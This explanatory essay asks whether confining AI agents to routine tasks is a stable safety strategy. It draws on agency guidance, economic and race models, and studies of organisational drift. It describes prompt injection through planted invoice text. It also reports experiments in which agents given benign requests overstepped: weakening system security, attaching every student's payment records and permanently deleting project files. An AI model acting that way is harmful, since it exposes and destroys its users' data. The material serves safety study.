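# Restricting AI agents to routine tasks: is it a stable safety strategy?

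## What the strategy is and who recommends it

AI agents are software that takes actions as well as producing text. One strategy for using them safely is to give them only repetitive, well-specified work in which mistakes do little harm, and leave everything else to people. Cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand jointly recommended a version of this strategy in May 2026, and the European Union's AI Act regulates some narrow procedural uses of AI more lightly. The strategy is attractive partly because organisations can adopt it without first making the underlying AI model trustworthy. Whether it works depends on how much harm the restriction prevents, and on whether organisations keep to it when giving agents a wider range of tasks would save money.

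A company that buys from several hundred suppliers might use an agent to handle their invoices. When a bill arrives by email, the agent reads it, finds the matching purchase order, compares quantities and prices, enters the amount in the accounting system and schedules the payment. An *agent* here is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments, with some independence from step-by-step instruction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system works in a loop. A large language model plans the next step, software called the harness turns the plan into an action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle starts again. Because of this loop, the invoice agent can do things that older accounting software cannot, such as searching the mailbox for a missing purchase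 order number.

A *routine task* is repetitive work that someone can specify in advance, such as processing invoices. Routine work is not necessarily low-risk. Sooner or later a supplier will ask for payment into a new bank account, or bill for half an order because the other half arrived broken. Such a case is an *exception* (or "edge case") if the specification does not cover it. A *permission* is a technical right to read, change or send something, whether or not the agent's task requires it. An agent that processes invoices needs permission to read the mailbox and write to the accounting system, but it may also be able to change suppliers' bank details because the same login allows it. An *approval step* is a point at which the agent must wait for a person to allow an action, such as any payment above 5,000 euros.

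### Four kinds of limit

A *task restriction* is a rule or technical limit that confines an agent to a stated set of routine tasks, such as processing invoices. An organisation decides separately what the agent can access, how closely someone monitors it and how capable it is, though people often speak as if the restriction settled all three.

| Limit on | Rule for the invoice agent | What the rule leaves open |
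|---|---|---|
| The task | Process supplier invoices and do no other work | How much money passes through the task |
| Permissions | Read the invoice mailbox and draft payments, with no access to bank details | Whether the agent drafts the right payments |
| Independence | Wait for a clerk before any payment leaves | Whether the clerk really checks |
| The model's capability | Run on a small model that can do little besides read invoices | The small model's own mistakes |

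The cyber agencies' own example shows that a routine task can be high-risk. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partner agencies, describes an organisation that uses an agent for procurement approvals and messages to vendors. For convenience, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later breaks into a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The scenario is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen, but it shows that excess permissions can allow serious harm even if the agent never leaves its routine job.

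An agent's permissions and its independence can also vary separately. An agent with read-only access can run unattended all night, while one that could empty the company's account may have to wait for a signature each time. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore puts them on separate axes, one for the data and systems an agent can access and one for the decisions that people keep for themselves.

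Most organisations buy an agent's capability rather than set it themselves. The invoice agent probably runs on a general-purpose model that other customers use to write software, and restricting it to clerical work does not make the model less capable. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, compare the situation with ordinary employment, where someone may be able to do a job alone and still need approval. They score each agent separately on what it can do and what the company allows. One of their agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. They judged it able to run the whole repair from a stated goal, but they keep a person supervising it because a careless repair can corrupt other data systems downstream. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) had already argued in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers choose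 how independent an agent is, and that growing capability does not determine that choice.

The unused skill matters most when an outsider can write the instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker can hide text in an invoice that the model then treats as a command. The attacker can then use any of the model's abilities, including ones that invoice work never requires, within the limits of the agent's permissions.

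AI systems become hard to control when they combine independence, breadth and skill, so a designer can lower the risk by removing any one of the three. A robotic lawn mower works alone, but it has little skill and only one use. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly skilled in one subject and takes no actions. Neither is hard to control. Restricting an agent to routine tasks narrows its job but leaves the model as broad as before. To narrow the model itself, developers have to filter its training data or train specific abilities out of it afterwards, and they have struggled to make that kind of removal last.

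### The joint guidance of May 2026

The central recommendation in the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies add that no agent should have broad or unrestricted access, and that a person should approve any action where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent at all, since eliminating the process may be less risky than automating it.

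The agencies seem not to mean "only" as a permanent limit, because they also recommend what they call progressive deployment, in which access and autonomy increase in phases and continuous evaluation shows when to expand or reduce the system's scope. In their conclusion, they advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and urge caution "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". They could mean that autonomy should increase while the tasks stay low-risk permanently, but that reading fits poorly with their advice on expanding scope.

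The agencies' own summaries of the guidance treat the low-risk limit differently. The web page by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) that introduces the guidance tells organisations in one sentence to deploy incrementally and to limit agents to low-risk tasks. The US National Security Agency's press release (NSA, 2026) mentions incremental deployment but not the low-risk limit. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) changed "only" to "begin with" in the list of recommendations that TechNation carried. In the trade press, MeriTalk's *CISA offers guide for careful agentic AI adoption* understandably describes low-risk use as a way to learn about the system before moving to more critical applications.

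Later advice is mixed. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to work out first how much autonomy an agent needs. According to DIGIT, it accepted that some agents would get access to live production systems and make decisions with little or no human intervention. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, still contains the sentence with "only".

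The guidance seems to treat low-risk work as a first stage, but it does not define when that stage ends. It asks designers to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk work cannot move into riskier work by itself, but the organisation can still assign it riskier work. The guidance sets no threshold that the agent must pass first, so the decision is left to the organisation, which stands to save money by giving the agent more to do.

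### Canada's public service and the case against full autonomy

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* sets more detailed rules for government staff. Under the guide, departments should consider an agent only when the intended outcomes are clear, the boundaries of its decisions are explicit, someone is accountable, and staff can test, monitor and manage the risks. Agents should read and draft by default. A person should confirm before an agent sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates a record, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to undo. The invoice agent would therefore prepare a payment and wait for a person to confirm it. These limits can move too, because the government expects permissions to increase as confidence grows.

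In one of the guide's illustrative cases, a department sets up an agent only to draft replies to the public and route cases. During a surge in demand, the agent begins to close cases because the ticketing software automatically marks a case as resolved after certain replies, and some clients get incomplete service. Nobody had widened the agent's task. The restriction failed because of a side effect in software that the designers had not considered part of the agent. The guide recommends blocking any change of status, pausing the agent if it attempts one, and giving staff a tested way to reopen cases. The Government of Canada also warns of "automation drift", in which busy employees start to treat an agent's recommendations as decisions, so the agent gains independence in practice without anyone changing a setting.

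In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face propose limiting agents by how much control people give up, whatever the task. They rank systems in five levels. At the lowest, the model only produces output. At the next three, it picks between branches of a program, then chooses tools and their inputs, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. They argue that nobody should build systems that do this beyond predefined constraints, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk. Supporters of full autonomy say artificial general intelligence might help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that even such a system should remain under some human control.

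Mitchell and colleagues base their case on a review of product claims and earlier research, sorted by values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. The review gives good reasons to expect risk to rise as people cede control, but it doesn't measure how fast. The line also doesn't protect the invoice agent's owner, because a system well below the top level can have access to the money. Mitchell and colleagues observe that an agent given a bank connection to make purchases easier could empty the account. Writing and running code has also become ordinary work for agents, and Zheng and colleagues list it among the skills of a "junior operator". Only the phrase "predefined constraints" still separates acceptable agents from unacceptable ones, and in practice it largely means permissions.

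### The case for keeping agents to routine work

The best argument for restricting an agent to routine tasks is that ordinary engineering methods, such as testing, can then be used. A company can run its agent on last year's invoices and compare the results with what its clerks did. No comparable test exists for an agent told to help run the finance department. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do well where software can check the output and errors surface quickly, and struggle in fields such as law, where only a qualified practitioner can judge the result. Routine work is often, though not always, easy to check in this way. The benefits of using agents may well lie in routine work too. The NCSC expects them particularly where tasks are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

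A narrow job also limits the damage an agent can do, mainly because it makes narrow permissions workable. Nobody can draw up a minimal list of access rights for an agent that might have to do anything. An invoice agent needs only a short list, and its mistakes cannot grow into a mass email or a bulk change to other records if it lacks the access to do either. Responsibility is also clearer, because a defined process can have a named owner. With a chain of agents that plan, retrieve and execute, the cyber agencies warn that investigators may be unable to tell which component caused an error.

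None of these advantages depends on knowing why a model fails. The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and limiting an agent's tasks remains useful under that assumption. The drawback is that people must still do all the work that the restriction keeps from the agent.

### Two tests of stability

A task restriction is *stable* if it prevents serious harm while in force and stays in force even when relaxing it would be advantageous. A restriction can prevent harm but not last. Suppose a company requires a clerk to approve every invoice payment its agent makes. Errors and fraud fall sharply, but the clerk becomes a bottleneck, and after one busy quarter the company exempts payments under 50,000 euros. A restriction can also last without preventing harm, as when a company keeps its agent strictly to invoices for ten years while the agent repeatedly pays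 forged ones.

If the company tests its agent on harder cases and a responsible manager widens its job because of the results, phased deployment is working as the agencies intended. It is more worrying if the company relaxes a limit because keeping it has become too expensive. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the claim in its title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. This is one official's remark, and it concerns human oversight rather than the choice of tasks, but a restriction that relies on approval steps faces the same staffing pressure.

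Three threats to stability recur in the evidence. Exceptions can make a safe job harmful, because the agent will do something with the unforeseen case and still has its permissions. Scope creep happens when a system gradually does more, or gains more access, without a new safety decision. For example, the invoice agent might start answering suppliers' questions and, some months later, editing their bank details. Competition makes restraint expensive, because a company that limits its agents to routine work may have a rival that cuts costs by letting its own do more.

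## Theoretical arguments for and against stability

An organisation that restricts an agent to invoices still has to tell it how to handle them, and no set of instructions covers every case. Economists and lawyers knew this problem from contracts between people long before AI. A *complete contingent contract* would fix what each party owes the other in every possible state of the world, but in practice nobody can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews the reasons and argues that most apply equally to the goals designers give machines.

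People who draft a contract can't think of every case, and covering the ones they do think of may take more time than it saves. Some conditions are also hard to put into words. An experienced clerk may recognise a suspicious invoice without being able to state the rule she uses. Sometimes drafters leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and to amend the terms then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. The order omits that the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas and that the farmer doesn't intend to deliver if a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

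Such gaps rarely end in disaster between people, because the parties fill them in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward depends only on boxes. A human mover with an equally short contract walks around the vase. She knows that law and custom add *implied terms* to the contract, and that she may have to pay for the breakage or lose the job if she ignores them. Designers easily overlook how much they rely on such terms. They think of fetching coffee as one task, but the robot must also avoid hurting anyone in the break room.

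The vase example has less force against current agents than it had in 2018. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing about systems that pursue a numerical reward. The invoice agent follows instructions in prose, and its language model was trained on text by people who would walk around a vase without being told, so it will often get the implied term right. But it still has to infer that term, and it has no wages or reputation to lose if it gets it wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents make this mistake.

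Economists who accept that contracts have gaps also ask who should decide when a gap appears. For an agent that processes invoices, the obvious rule is that it stops and a clerk decides. This rule makes a task restriction much sturdier than any list of cases could, but it works only if the agent notices that it has left its specification, and the agent may miss a good forgery because it looks like an ordinary invoice. The rule also requires a clerk who is able to judge the flagged cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to do so in practice. A clerk who must clear 300 flagged invoices before lunch has only formal authority, because there is too little time to examine each one.

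### How often harmful exceptions occur

Let *p* be the chance that the agent meets an exception in a single run and handles it harmfully. If the runs are independent, the chance that the agent handles at least one exception harmfully in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose the agent processes 10,000 invoices a day and *p*, the chance that it causes a harmful exception on any one invoice, is 1 in 50,000. The agent avoids harm on 99.998% of invoices but still causes one harmful exception every five days on average. Over 30 days, the company should expect about six, and the chance of at least one is 99.75%.

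Real inputs differ in risk, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each input its own probability of failure, *p*ᵢ. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ). The paper finds that much of the risk often comes from the few inputs with the highest probabilities. One supplier with a strange invoice format might account for most of the invoice agent's failures, and a test that left out that supplier would make the agent look much safer than it is.

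The total damage depends on both how often exceptions occur and how much damage the agent's permissions allow each one to do. If the agent can't make a payment over 5,000 euros without approval, six wrong payments a month cost at most 30,000 euros, some of which the company will recover. If the agent can also change bank details, a single exception could divert a large supplier's payments for months. Clerks make mistakes too, and the company should compare the agent with them rather than with a flawless worker. A restriction can still prevent serious harm despite regular exceptions, provided that no single exception can do much damage.

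The harder problem is showing in advance that *p* is small. Under the statistical rule of three, *n* independent runs without a harmful exception give 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*. To show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 50,000, the company needs 150,000 clean runs, or 15 days of invoices, which is feasible. To show that the agent causes no more than one harmful exception a year, it needs about 11 million clean runs, or three years of invoices. A pilot with 1,000 invoices would probably find nothing at either rate. A clean result would rule out only rates above 3 in 1,000, which at this company's volume means 30 harmful exceptions a day.

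Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They calculate that an observer who knows only that a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing should put the chance of it running for a further time *t* without failing at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 15 days without failure, the chance of another 15 is one in two, and the chance of another 90 is one in seven. An observer who starts with good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

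Fixing exceptions as they appear helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system in which total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the estimated average time between failures rose only 3.7-fold. Engineers find and remove the common faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The invoice agent's list of known exceptions will probably also grow quickly in the first weeks and then slowly, with no clear sign that it is complete.

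Jones and colleagues partly address the shortage of test data. They sample many outputs for each test input to measure small probabilities directly, then extrapolate to estimate the risk from the riskiest inputs in a larger sample. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is accurate enough to be useful for ranking risks, but for the invoice company, a factor of ten is the difference between one harmful exception every five days and two a day.

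These calculations hold only if the inputs stay the same, but new suppliers arrive, tax rules change, and a fraudster who finds a forgery that works will send it again. Exceptions may also come in batches, for instance when a large supplier redesigns its invoice form. If the harmful ones always arrived ten at a time, the average would still be one every five days, but the chance of seeing any in a given month would fall from 99.75% to about 45%. The company would have more months without harmful exceptions, but more of them in the months when they did occur, and a month without any would be weaker evidence that all was well.

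### What the last few per cent are worth

When a clerk resolves a new kind of exception, the company can add her answer to the agent's instructions. This is sensible maintenance, and it also expands the agent's job. The gain from expanding it further can be large. If the agent works 20 times as fast as people and takes over a share *f* of a job, the speed-up for the whole job is 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/20).

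| Share automated | Hours of human work left | Hours of agent work | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 4 | 24 | 4.2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 6.9 times |
| 95% | 5 | 4.75 | 9.75 | 10.3 times |
| 99% | 1 | 4.95 | 5.95 | 16.8 times |

Raising the share of work that is automated from 80% to 90% adds 2.7 to the speed-up. Raising it from 95% to 99% adds 6.6, though it takes less than half as much work away from people. By this measure, automating the last exceptions is the most valuable, yet the task restriction is meant to keep those cases from the agent.

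Each percentage point of the job that is automated saves the same 0.95 hours, whether it is the first or the last. A company with a fixed number of invoices and no hurry therefore gains no more from automating the last exceptions than from automating the easy cases. Since the last exceptions are harder to automate, it may reasonably stop at 90 or 95%. The growing returns in the table matter to a company that can sell more if it works faster, or that can't hire enough clerks. Much of the disagreement over whether restrictions can last is about which kind of company is more common.

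In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen assumes the hurried kind. He was arguing against a stricter proposal than task restriction. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that advanced AI could work as a *tool* that calculates the best action and displays it, as Google Maps displays a route, leaving people to decide whether to carry it out. Gwern replies with Amdahl's law, the same arithmetic as in the table. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, no improvement to the algorithm can more than double the speed of the process. He concludes that tool AI is a "highly unstable equilibrium", because people who let their AI act will outcompete people who don't.

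Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to look at, run experiments and decide how long to think will learn more than one that passively receives examples. An agent can also limit itself to giving advice when that works best, so in principle the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool.

Only part of this argument applies to task restrictions. A restricted agent already acts, so the pressure Gwern describes remains only where the agent stops and waits for a person. His argument about learning is mostly irrelevant here, because an employer who limits an agent to processing invoices doesn't change how the developer trained the model. And an agent that is at least as able as a tool may leave its owner worse off if the owner has to pay for its accidents. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even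 stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain.

In recent economic models, the pressure to automate a human step also depends on where it sits in the process. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps. When AI performs several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the last output. A human step in the middle adds another check. Suppose the agent matches an invoice to its order, a clerk judges whether a discrepancy matters, and the agent books the payment. If each check of the agent's work takes two minutes and the judgement takes three, the clerk spends seven minutes per invoice. If the agent does all three steps, the clerk makes a single two-minute check at the end. Even if one attempt in five fails and the agent has to start again, she spends an average of two and a half minutes per invoice.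 The company therefore saves time by giving the agent the judgement, even though the clerk is better at it. But the company benefits only if her final check catches the failures, and a bad judgement in the middle may not be visible in the booked payment.

Demirer and colleagues also predict that firms will adopt AI in jumps. While AI is unreliable, small improvements change little. Past some threshold, a longer chain of AI steps becomes worthwhile, and the firm hands over several steps at once. A restriction could therefore look stable for years because nobody had much to gain by relaxing it, and then disappear in one reorganisation. The available data fit the theory, since AI is more likely to perform a given kind of step in workflows where it also performs the neighbouring ones. But the data don't show that any firm abandoned a limit it had adopted for safety. If the theory is right, a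 firm that wants its human step to last should put it at the end of the chain, where it interrupts least, for example at the release of payments.

Two other models support the same conclusion. In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell (2026) considers workers who get better at one task by practising related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster gains little, because workers keep doing some of them to stay in practice. The large gain comes from automating the rest. An invoice clerk who sees only exceptions may likewise get worse at recognising a normal invoice. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) considers tasks that depend on one another, so that progress on one is worth little without progress on the others. Investment then leans towards the tasks with the least data. Exceptions are rare and leave little data, so they would attract the investment. However, the model reaches full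 automation only in the limit, as data grow without bound, which could take a very long time.

The case for leaving exceptions to people comes from *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026). The title refers to a theory of production, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, in which the qualities of separate tasks multiply, so one weak part spoils the whole. If ten steps each come out right 99% of the time, the whole process comes out right about 90% of the time. If one step drops to 80%, the whole drops to 73%. The speed of an agent that is mediocre at exceptions would therefore not make up for the lost reliability. Gans and Goldfarb also describe a "focus mechanism", in which machines take over some tasks and workers do the others better because they have more time for them. For example, a clerk who no longer types in totals can take ten minutes to ring a supplier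 about a changed bank account.

Their model doesn't establish that restriction is stable, because automating one task also changes the return to automating others, and firms may automate tasks in bundles. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans expects judgement to remain a bottleneck in professional services, medicine and management, but machines may displace people more directly in clerical work. If he is right, the economic case for keeping a person to handle exceptions is weakest in the repetitive office work that official guidance recommends for agents.

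### Two firms and the cost of accidents

Whether a firm takes these gains also depends on its rivals. Suppose two firms sell the same service, and each can either restrict its agents to routine tasks or extend them to exceptions. If both restrict, each earns 10. If only one extends, it wins business worth 4 from the other. Any firm that extends also has an expected accident cost of *c*.

| | The rival restricts | The rival extends |
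|---|---|---|
| The firm restricts | 10 | 6 |
| The firm extends | 14 − *c* | 10 − *c* |

When *c* = 3, a firm earns 11 by extending and 10 by restricting if its rival restricts, and 7 by extending and 6 by restricting if its rival extends. Both firms therefore extend and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had restricted. When *c* = 5, extending earns 9 rather than 10 if the rival restricts, and 5 rather than 6 if the rival extends, so both firms restrict and earn 10 each. The threshold is *c* = 4 because extending gains a firm 4 in business and costs it *c*, whatever the rival does.

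Liability matters because *c* includes only the harm that the firm pays for. Suppose an extending firm's accidents cause an expected harm of 6, half of it to suppliers and customers. Then *c* is 3 and both firms extend. If the law makes them pay for all the harm, *c* rises to 6 and both restrict, although the agents are no safer. The effect is weaker if victims can't trace the harm to the firm, if the firm would go bankrupt before paying, or if its insurer charges the same premium for restricted and extended agents.

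The game also assumes that extending only moves business from one firm to the other, which favours restraint. In practice, extending may also save money. If it saves each firm *v*, firms extend whenever *c* is below 4 + *v*, but this leaves them jointly worse off only if *c* is also above *v*. When the savings exceed the full cost of accidents, including the part that falls on others, the restriction is wasteful and dropping it is not a failure.

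*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a harsher contest, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) measures how much the team minds losing. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is low, teams differ little in capability, and cutting safety is an effective way to win.

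When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than losing, where *s* is the safety level. But with *n* teams, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams choose that level, or full safety if it exceeds 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety.

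In this model a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else, so making teams liable for the harm would give them no extra incentive to be safe. Teams cut safety because losing is also bad for them. More information can raise the risk. For two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability.

Competition in invoice processing is much milder. It has no single winner, firms can win back lost customers, and an accident doesn't end the market. The percentages therefore don't apply to office agents, but the direction of the effects may. If so, restraint should be hardest in markets with many close rivals where cutting corners brings a large advantage. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a ratchet, in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others until no team gains by lowering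 them further.

### Drift

In the two-firm game, each firm openly chooses whether to relax its limit, but limits can also erode without anyone deciding to relax them. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) drew on decades of industrial accident research at Risø, Denmark's national laboratory. He describes workers as operating within three boundaries, past which the firm goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable or the work becomes unsafe. Workers constantly make small changes to how they do things, while management pushes them to cut costs and they try to save effort. Both pressures move work towards the safety boundary, and it will very likely end up there unless something counteracts them.

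Extra safeguards don't necessarily stop the movement. Where several protect against the same accident, dropping one has no visible effect, so people learn that they can do without it. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, harbour and timetable had all contributed to the accident. Different people made them at different times, each trying to save costs, and none could see how all the decisions fitted together. The invoice company could drift in the same way. The finance department raises the approval limit to 8,000 euros. The IT department saves itself a few support requests a week by giving the agent's login access to supplier records. The accounts manager halves the spot checks because they never find anything. Any one of these changes might be harmless if the other two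 safeguards stayed as they were.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is a sociologist's study of drift inside an organisation that followed its own procedures. Engineers had found erosion after earlier flights in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, she found that nobody had broken the rules or knowingly gambled with lives. Her later chapter *System Effects* adds that many parts showed anomalies on every mission, so one more anomaly did not look like a warning.

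The 24 shuttle flights that returned before Challenger's last launch were weak evidence of safety, because by the rule of three, 24 successes can't exclude a failure rate of one in eight. An invoice company has far more data but can also read too much into past successes, especially if it judges each new limit against the previous one. If it raises a 5,000-euro approval limit by half every quarter because the last quarter went well, the limit reaches about 128,000 euros after two years, though nobody ever proposed that figure.

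Rasmussen and Vaughan both worked backwards from disasters, which in Rasmussen's case included Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. Organisations that faced the same pressure but kept their safety margins don't produce accident reports, so these studies explain how drift happens but can't show how common it is. Rasmussen also observes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. By contrast, a permission enforced by software doesn't weaken through habit. Someone has to change the setting, and the change leaves a record. A technical limit should therefore outlast a written policy with the same content, although a record may not prevent drift, since NASA's engineers also documented and reviewed their decisions.

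Rasmussen recommends making the boundary of safe operation explicit and visible to the people who work near it. He has little faith in safety campaigns, which work only while somebody keeps up the pressure, or in wide margins, which erode unpredictably. A cap on an agent's payments is a visible boundary in his sense, unlike a rule such as "low-risk tasks only". The cap is more visible if every request to raise it has to show the original figure beside the current one.

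### What could keep a restriction in place

In the two-firm game, a firm restricts its agents if the accident cost it bears, plus any other advantage of restraint, exceeds the 4 it would win by extending, so replies to the pessimists must show that this total can exceed 4. Buyers who value predictability may help close the gap. At *c* = 3, a restricted firm needs to earn only slightly more than 1 extra from them. Gans and Goldfarb's model suggests why some would pay this, since a single bad input can spoil everything a customer builds on it. Damage to a firm's reputation also favours restraint by raising *c*. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, one reader similarly objects to *Racing to the Precipice* that developers need some safety for their systems to be effective at all. But buyers can reward restraint only if they can recognise it, and they cannot tell from an invoice whether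 a clerk checked it.

Repetition can also sustain restraint. Suppose each firm restricts its agents for as long as the other does, and extends them permanently once the other has done so. At *c* = 3, a firm that extends first earns 11 instead of 10 for one round, then 7 instead of 10 in every later round. Extending first is worthwhile only if the firm values next round's profit at less than a quarter of this round's, and almost any firm that expects to stay in business values it more than that. This again depends on visibility, because a firm can't respond to a breach it doesn't see. The threat of retaliation is also a weaker deterrent among many competitors, since retaliation punishes the restrained firms along with the one that extended first. Mutual extension also remains an equilibrium, so if all firms start out with extended agents, none has a reason to restrict its own unilaterally.

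Where trust is missing, a regulator can use a penalty instead. At *c* = 3, the expected fine has to exceed 1. If inspectors discover one breach in ten, the fine itself must exceed 10, which is a restricted firm's entire profit for the round. Better inspection lowers the fine needed, and technical limits that leave records make inspection easier.

Most of these results depend on how *c* changes over time, and it will probably fall. As agents improve, they make fewer harmful mistakes, while the business a firm can win by extending them stays the same or grows. Suppose a firm bears a third of the harm its agents cause. It will extend them as soon as its own share drops below 4, when the total expected harm is still close to 12. Tighter permissions also lower *c*, which makes extension more attractive. Rasmussen expected this kind of adjustment whenever a safety measure widens the margin, and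 he cites anti-lock brakes, whose benefit drivers can use up by driving less carefully. The firm has some justification for extending an agent's job if the permissions have reduced everyone's losses. But it has the same incentive if *c* has fallen because an insurer or a contract now passes the losses to others, which leaves the agent as dangerous as before.

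## Experiments on agents given ordinary tasks

The harm a restricted agent does depends largely on *p*, the chance that it handles a case harmfully, and *p* can't be derived from theory. Researchers have looked for evidence by giving agents ordinary computer work and checking what they do. Many of these experiments use *computer-use agents*, which operate a desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing. In most of the experiments, nobody attacks the agent and the user means no harm.

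### Harmless requests with harmful results

In one experiment, a user asks an agent to set up a restricted account on a computer. The agent does so, but it also turns on password logins for the whole machine, which makes it easier to break into. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected this case and hundreds of others with a program called AutoElicit.

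AutoElicit starts from OSWorld, a standard collection of desktop tasks such as editing files, changing settings and moving data between office programs. Given a task, a language model proposes a harm that could plausibly happen along the way and slightly rewords the request to make that harm more likely. The new wording must keep the original goal, sound like something a real user would type, allow a safe interpretation and never mention the harm. Three other models score it against these rules. The process produced 361 starting variations from 66 tasks.

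The program then gives a variation to the agent and checks whether the agent does anything harmful. If it doesn't, AutoElicit rewords the request based on what happened and tries again, up to ten times. Jones, Zhang and colleagues exclude simple slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save. If an agent writes out its reasoning, they count the case only if the reasoning shows that the agent took the harmful step deliberately, usually because it had misread what the user wanted.

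| Agent | Variations that led to harm, system tasks | Variations that led to harm, tasks across several programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% of 109 | 60.8% of 194 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6% of 136 | 67.8% of 171 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% of 60 | 86.7% of 60 |

Most of the harms were modest. For Haiku, about one variation in ten led to harm that the automatic judge rated high or critical. In one of the worse cases, a user wanted to remind students about unpaid tuition and asked the agent to include supporting finance documents. The agent attached a file with every student's payment status. In another, a user asked the agent to tidy up a software project before saving it, and the agent permanently deleted the project's files.

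The automatic judge was somewhat too strict. Three researchers reviewed 166 of the cases it flagged and confirmed 79.5% by majority vote, though they were unanimous on only 70.5%. They confirmed 76.8% of the cases for Haiku, which would lower its harm rate from 72.5% to roughly 56%. In 50 runs the judge had rated safe, the researchers found only one harm it had missed.

The harms were also repeatable. Jones, Zhang and colleagues reran 152 successful cases five times each with the same wording, and Haiku caused harm in 57.6% of the reruns. They then tested 117 human-verified wordings, 50 found with Haiku and 67 with Opus, three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the wordings caused harm at least once. A wording that misleads one model therefore has a fair chance of misleading another, including one from a different developer.

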